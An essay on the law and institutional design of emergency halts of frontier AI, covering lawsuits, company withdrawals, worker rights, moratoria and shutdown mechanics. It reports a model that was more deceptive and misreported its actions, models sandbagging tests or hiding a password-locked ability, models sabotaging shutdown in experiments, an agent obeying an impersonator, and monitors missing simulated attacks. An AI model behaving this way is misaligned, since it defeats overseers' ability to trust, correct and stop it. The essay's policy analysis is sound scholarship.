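On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofit groups (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. Existing models would stay in use.

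No California statute specifically empowers a judge to halt AI development, so the advocacy groups suing AI companies rely on the state's law against unfair competition. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the risk to humanity. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Boston 25 News) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which strengthens theirs.

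The order itself would be harder to justify and enforce. If a company trained a model that was better than its predecessor at programming but worse at chemistry, a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable", and there is no agreed way to measure that. Developers outside the case could carry on. The worst harm the groups fear has not happened, so the judge would be relying on forecasts.

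Similar requests are before other judges. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight states asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

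In 2025 a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI met its own safety promises. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to his Scientific American essay *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, reprinted by Today Headline. This objection is strong against a court order that would set the pace of a whole industry, but much weaker against an order to switch off one system that is doing damage, because judges have long stopped individual factories and other nuisances.

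A legislature has the best claim to settle the larger question, since its members answer to voters and debate in public, but it is far too slow for an emergency. In the panic of 2008, Congress took about two weeks to pass the bank rescue after the Treasury asked for it. Legislators are better suited to writing the halt power beforehand and to deciding whether a temporary halt should become a lasting ban, as the German parliament did with the old reactors in 2011.

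### A company that stops itself

The developer of an AI model usually learns of a fault first and can withdraw the model without anyone's permission. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of release, after it began producing racist messages.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In the company's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Nobody was using the model, and no public authority had the test results, so no official could have acted on them.

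The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Outsiders can't easily tell how rare, because companies need not announce such decisions. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had delayed its development in February and April of that year without saying so at the time. Outsiders are even less likely to hear about it when a company sees the same warning signs and carries on.

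The company also sets the standard it has to meet and can lower it when a rival is about to release something better. Withdrawing a popular product would cost more than shelving an unreleased one, and the written policies are weaker on withdrawal. Perez found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold models in some circumstances, but that none of their frameworks provides for halting a model already running.

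In September Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. Evaluators could tell the public when a company ignored its own standards, which would improve accountability a good deal, but they would work under a contract and could not order a halt.

### Workers who see the danger

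In July 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death twelve days earlier. Their employer reprimanded them and sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and have no time to call in inspectors.

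The rule lets workers protect themselves but gives them no power over the factory. The Court pointed out that they could not order the employer to repair the screen or clear other people from the area. Under this rule, a worker who sees a leak in a chemical plant can leave but cannot order a shutdown.

California narrowed this gap in its oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Any employee may now recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This makes sense for a refinery, where an abrupt stop can cause an explosion. But the rule depends on the operator listening, and operators can misread the evidence too. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed a series of alarms to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The plant was releasing a toxic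 gas, which killed four workers.

An AI engineer has fewer rights to halt dangerous work than a refinery worker. If she finds that a model has been hiding its actions, she can tell her manager or refuse to work on it. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to a superior or the authorities. Neither state lets her order or formally recommend a halt, and the official who receives her report may also lack the power to order one.

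Letting every employee switch off a service with hundreds of millions of users would probably be a mistake. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. The Californian arrangement would suit AI companies better if they also had to answer each recommendation in writing within a few hours, which would make it hard for managers to say later that nobody had warned them.

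### An international body

Most international bodies cannot order a halt. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and advises, but it cannot close a reactor. The European aviation agency could ground the 737 MAX across many countries in 2019 because governments had already agreed to share that power through European law.

Without such an agreement, cooperation depends on goodwill. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that spread between computers from November 2008, was too widespread for any one company to contain, so antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because members would have left.

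*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that companies, governments and eventually world leaders should all be able to trigger shutdowns, with a five-minute rehearsal every six months. The rehearsals would reveal which companies could not comply. But a shared switch would require governments to trust each other's evidence, and a government that suspected a rival of wanting to slow its industry would have good reason to ignore a shutdown signal.

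### People who act without any authority

On 22 February 2025 members of the protest group Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. Police cut the chain. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, unlawful assembly, interfering with a business and refusing to disperse (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). The judge dismissed the interference charge on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to fourteen days in jail (Gazetteer SF, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*).

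Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, the defence that might also protect a minister who closes a laboratory without legal authority. California's standard jury instructions require the defendant to prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also prove that she reasonably believed the act was necessary and did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

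A technician who sees an AI agent disabling a hospital's ventilators, cannot reach anyone in charge, and breaks into a locked room to unplug the server would probably meet every condition of the defence. Kaufmyn's case was much weaker, even though Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, testified for her. The danger she feared had no definite date, she could campaign or sue, and a chain on an office door on a Saturday could not stop computations in data centres elsewhere. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes an AI researcher as saying that the jury rejected the defence.

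Kaufmyn did much of what Gross asks of an official who breaks the law. She acted openly, gave her reasons and stood trial, and the jury declined to excuse her. Gross relies on fear of punishment to restrain officials, but that fear does not restrain someone who wants the publicity. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn was prepared to go to jail if it helped spread the group's warnings. A private person also has no office to lose, and nobody has chosen her to judge dangers for the public.

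The risk of a mistaken halt grows with the number of people who may each impose one. Suppose each person who considers a halt has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that one is needed. If a hundred citizens decide independently and any of them may act, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a minister deciding alone. The necessity defence limits this risk by requiring an emergency that a reasonable person would recognise, whereas Gross's model leaves the first decision to the conscience of whoever acts.

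### Dividing the power

Since no candidate passes every test, a legislature can split the decision. The simplest way is to require two bodies to agree before a halt begins, but this makes a missed danger more likely. Suppose a regulator and an expert panel would each miss one real danger in ten and wrongly halt one safe product in twenty, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both had to agree, they would miss 19 real dangers in 100 and wrongly halt one safe product in 400.

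| Rule for starting a halt | Real dangers missed | Safe products halted |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.25% |
| Either may order it | 1% | 9.75% |

If either body may order a halt, almost every dangerous product is halted, but so is nearly one safe product in ten. That many mistaken halts may be reasonable if each lasts a few days, but it is far too many if each lasts a year. The law could therefore let either body start a halt but require both to agree to extend it, by which time they should have better evidence. The two bodies would often make the same mistakes because both would depend on the same company's data, so the second body needs its own access to the product and its own experts.

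The first period has to be long enough for the second body to examine the evidence. If the Commerce Department had needed a judge's approval within seven days, it would have had to show its evidence against Fable 5 by 19 June, eleven days before it lifted the controls. With a one-day limit, the judge might not have had time to do more than approve whatever the department submitted.

The law must also say what happens if the second body does not answer in time. If the halt then ends, a dangerous system may restart because a court was busy. If the halt continues, as Lieu's bill would allow while the department reconsiders its own order, the second body may never have to decide. Ending the halt is the better rule when the company can pause again quickly and the harm is reversible. Where one more day of operation could release a virus or let someone copy a model's weights, the halt should continue,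 and the law should set a date by which the second body must decide.

Perez proposes that an agency issue emergency orders to cloud companies and others who control the infrastructure on which AI agents run. Each order would state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and name who may certify that the system can restart. The official who ordered the halt should not be the certifier, because that official has a reason to keep finding faults if the original one turns out to be trivial.

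## Where the comparison with a state of emergency fails

An order that gives reasons, expires soon and needs a second official to lift it looks much like the emergency rules that Ackerman and others wrote for detention and martial law. Those writers had wars and terrorist attacks in mind, and their rules suit a technology halt only where the halt raises the same problems.

Emergency halts share several problems with states of emergency. An official who halts a technology has to act before she knows all the facts, as a government does after a first bombing. She is under pressure, and people under pressure fix on one danger and miss another, as Holmes warns. She may also have a hidden motive. The power to halt one company's product is far weaker than the power to detain opponents, but a government can still use it to punish a critic, which is why the June order against Anthropic raised suspicion.

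Courts also tend to defer to officials who claim urgency, though they defer less in cases about a rig or a reactor than in cases about national security. Lutnick relied on national security, so a court would probably have treated his letter more like a military order than an order grounding an aircraft.

### A danger that only its maker has measured

People can see a flood for themselves, but a danger in an AI model may show up only in test results that the developer holds, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

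This is a problem for Ackerman's scheme, which takes effect only after an actual attack. It also weakens Posner and Vermeule's case for leaving emergencies to the executive, since they assume the executive knows more than Congress and the courts. But the developer knows most about a frontier model, and a minister may depend on the company's account as much as a judge would. A court that defers to the minister may then be relying indirectly on the company's data.

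The developer's own results can mislead too. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests for abilities that would have prevented their release. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the user entered a password. He also cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who argues that a more capable system could work out which attempts to gain power people would notice and try only the others. Fewer reported incidents might then mean that the danger has become harder to see.

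Carlsmith's argument is plausible, but it would make a bad trigger for a halt. If both incidents and their absence justify a halt, no evidence can count against one, and an official with a bad motive could use the argument against any company. A legislature could treat the argument as a reason to demand more outside testing and still require a positive finding before anyone stops a model.

Epidemics also begin unseen, and everybody could see that two 737 MAXs had crashed, so a hidden onset does not always distinguish technological dangers from other emergencies. The difference matters most for a technology whose first visible failure might be its worst.

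### Halts of days and moratoria of years

A state of emergency is supposed to end with a return to normal life. A Roman dictator gave up his office within six months, and Rossiter wanted the government to go back as nearly as possible to its earlier form. A peace treaty can end a war, but people still know how to build a dangerous technology after it is halted. Boeing could remove the danger from the 737 MAX because it lay in one design. Repairing one product does not remove a danger that lies in an ability anyone with enough chips and the right methods can reproduce.

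A halt can also become harder to maintain over time. If governments forbid any training run that needs more than 10,000 chips, and researchers halve the computing power needed for the same result each year, then after ten years a run that once took 10,000 chips would take about ten. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues think a long halt may have to restrict research into better methods as well as the supply of computing power.

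*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an urgent stop from a lasting one. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, expect AI that far surpasses people to cause human extinction if development continues as it is. They use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments would use it first to contain an immediate threat, such as an AI system acting outside human control, and then to hold a short pause. A "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that could last for decades, until researchers have good grounds for thinking that work can resume safely. Barnett and Scher accept that there is too little political will for a Halt today, but they ask governments to build the Off Switch anyway so that a Halt is an option.

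More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, have asked for something similar. They published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The tools they requested would provide part of the Off Switch, but their statement did not commit anyone to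 the Halt.

OpenAI's conduct that month illustrates why duration matters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can catch up after a short pause, but if it stopped for years while its rivals carried on, it would lose its position and the dangerous work would continue elsewhere.

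Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban would cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, as well as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The pause would stop advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years.

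| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Frontier AI development and use worldwide | When researchers can justify resuming, possibly after decades |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing yet, as it asks only for the means to slow down | Not stated |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Development of the most advanced AI in the United States | When a new department is running and has rules |
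| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence | Never |

Nothing a developer does could end the Sanders-Casar pause. Airlines could fly the 737 MAX again once they had modified it, but even the maker of a safe model would have to wait for the government to set up a department. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the department would have to be fully staffed first, so a president who disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. The data centre bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would similarly forbid new construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. Unlike restrictions with an expiry clause, the restrictions in these bills would continue if officials did nothing. The design may be deliberate, since it would give companies that usually lobby against regulation a strong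 reason to want it.

The bill's definition is also a problem, because a court might find that current models match people across "a broad range" of tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws. Casar told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but the summary's wording does not guarantee that.

Despite its faults, a bill is the right instrument for a moratorium lasting years. An official may order a halt without debate when there is no time for one, but that justification expires after a few months. Lazar makes this argument about emergencies in general, and the Supreme Court's ruling against the SEC's successive ten-day orders fits it. A longer halt also raises a different question. A regulator thinking about next week has to judge whether a product is likely to hurt somebody, while anyone thinking about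 the next twenty years has to weigh the danger against the medicines and wealth that a halt would prevent. Barnett and Scher themselves list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a Halt. Engineers have no special authority to make that choice for everybody else, and in the United States only Congress can create a federal crime or fund a new department.

A legislature may refuse to impose a moratorium. The Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and the day before its launch President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted no part in international regulation of AI. An official who sincerely expected human extinction might then be tempted to impose a moratorium by decree. Gross's model would help her less than it helps a minister who locks one laboratory for a weekend. Jefferson's president could buy the Floridas in a single act and then ask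 Congress to approve it, but a moratorium needs companies to obey every day. If Congress had already voted a moratorium down, she would be asking it to ratify what it had rejected. Barnett and colleagues' better answer is to start early on the parts that take longest, such as tracking where advanced chips are.

### Whose freedom a halt restricts

Most safeguards in emergency theory exist because governments use emergencies to lock people up, forbid meetings and censor newspapers. A halt order binds a few companies and affects other people only by stopping them from using certain products. Gross's fear that lawful emergency powers will spread is therefore a weaker objection to a power to ground aircraft than to a power to detain or censor.

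The risk that restrictions will spread to more people matters more the longer a halt lasts. Barnett and colleagues list measures that a lasting restriction on AI might need, several of which would affect individuals. Governments might track where leading researchers are and whom they work for, monitor their computers, ban certain lines of research and limit sales of ordinary consumer hardware such as gaming processors. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers but doubt that this would be possible once powerful models had spread. They acknowledge that the measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". Restrictions that began with a dozen companies would by then apply to anyone who writes a certain kind of program, which is the kind of spread that Gross describes.

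They reply that acting early restricts fewer people. A few dozen advanced factories make the chips that AI developers need, and other governments could use satellite images or electricity use to check whether a factory had stopped. Stopping new chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades without restricting existing computers or research. The plan works only if governments adopt it before too many chips exist, and in 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years.

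Barnett and Scher concede that a government could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and they rely on careful design and enforcement by several countries to reduce the risk. Shared enforcement would protect one country's industry from another country's government, but it would do less for a researcher whose own government was watching her with the others' approval.

### Stopping without doing damage

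Theorists of emergency powers argue mostly about who may decide and for how long, and Schmitt centres his theory on the decision. With a machine, carrying out the decision may be harder than making it, because a badly executed stop can hurt people even when the official was right to order it.

Perez shows how the difficulty grows with the complexity of the machine. Even an escalator has two ways of stopping. On the Washington Metro, an ordinary halt slowed the steps over as much as sixty inches, while an emergency stop was immediate and could throw riders off balance. The transit authority was so worried about pranksters that it did not publicise the emergency buttons, and it put up signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

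A chemical plant cannot safely stop all at once, so engineers design a sequence of steps that brings the process to a safe state. Much of this sequence runs automatically, which makes it vulnerable to tampering. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

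On a railway, stopping one train endangers the next. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the driver of the next train. On modern carriages, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations sends the driver a message instead of applying the brakes, because the next platform is usually a safer place to stop. This works only if someone responds to the alarm. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

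A stopped machine can still be dangerous. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles above Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air leaked away, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. About 15 minutes later it derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

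The firefighters switched off the burning engine, as anyone would expect, and so removed one of the two things holding the train. Canadian regulators responded by changing the rules for leaving a stopped train. Among other things, they forbade railways to leave a locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track.

A halted AI agent can leave a payment half made or a task scheduled on another company's server. Lac-Mégantic suggests that a halt order should state the condition in which the company must leave the system and who will watch it. None of the emergency theorists supplies such a rule. Lazar comes closest, because she treats an emergency decision as one step in a sequence. Every one of these accidents also strengthens Holmes's case for rehearsed scripts. The firefighters' act was fast and protective, as Scarry's examples seemed to favour, but they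 also needed somebody who knew about the brakes.

### Orders that end at the border

A government that declares an emergency can usually send police or soldiers wherever the order applies, but an order to halt an AI model may have no effect on a copy in another country. Courts disagree about how far orders to internet companies should reach. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove certain search results worldwide. Two years later the European Union's highest court declined to require worldwide removal under EU data-protection law.

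Even within one country, there may be no single place to halt an AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that a company can turn off a server, but strong AI systems run across many. It describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would work only with a valid authorisation. Countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate to ensure that every advanced chip had the mechanism. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against attack. Barnett and colleagues are less hopeful, saying that chip-based controls lack working prototypes.

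An AI system might also work against the order. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction to the system prompt, which ranks above a user's requests, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and models often suspect a test. In realistic, harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. The two cases of resistance in Perez's incident data were milder. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from the police officer who had stopped it. In the other, a chatbot kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

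Agents can also obey too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A halt mechanism therefore has to check who is giving the order, and also work when the agent resists.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) contends that autonomous AI has a form of power that does not come from law or the state, and that it could sideline the state's ability to make and enforce law. If that were true, Schmitt's sovereign could decide on the exception without any effect. But the article underrates how much an AI agent depends on other people. The agent runs on someone's servers and acts through someone's accounts, and a state can give orders to whoever owns them within its territory. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on such outside controls,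 which the agent cannot alter.

Companies have started to build systems that detect dangerous AI activity. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Unless the staff identify a false alarm within thirty minutes, they must pause the activity. OpenAI says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Monitors miss a lot, however. In work on an earlier model, Anthropic tested its own monitors against forty simulated attacks, running each attack ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitors caught only eight in all ten trials.

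The executive's limited reach is a problem for Posner and Vermeule's account as well as Schmitt's. Posner and Vermeule expect a strong executive to get its way in a crisis, and the Commerce Department did so in June because one American company held the weights. If a model had been copied, the same executive would have to persuade foreign governments and cloud companies, with evidence, to cooperate.

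### When millions lose a service

Despite these differences, it would be a mistake for officials to treat an AI halt as routine regulation between an agency and a company when it closes something on which a large part of the population depends. Perez writes that the dispute in June was about stopping a service used by hundreds of millions. That number must refer to Anthropic's service as a whole, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and the order covered only the two newest models. But a similar order against every model a large company runs would affect far more people than the grounding of the 737 MAX, which took fewer than 400 aircraft out of service worldwide.

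Ordinary regulatory procedure gives the company a hearing but largely ignores its users. When an aircraft was grounded, passengers could take another, but a clinic that has built its records around one AI model may need months to change supplier if that model is halted. A state of emergency is recognised by who loses which legal protections, and this test does not cover the clinic's loss because people generally have no legal right to a chatbot. People who rely on a model for news or to write their own work have a stronger complaint, since a halt may also limit what they can read and say.

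Whether there is a substitute matters more than the number of users. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants at once, and the population would have no substitute for days. In early September 2026, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. If hospitals and utilities came to depend on a few AI models in the same way, a regulator who halted all those models at once over a shared flaw would create a national crisis, even if the engineering were sound.

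A halt on that scale should carry some of the safeguards of a state of emergency after all. The government should explain its decision publicly and keep essential users running on an older model where that is safe. The legislature should vote on the halt within days, as Ackerman proposed for detention, although a vote against should not by itself restart a system that is still dangerous. A statute passed in advance could require a vote on any order that would leave hospitals, utilities or emergency services without a working substitute.
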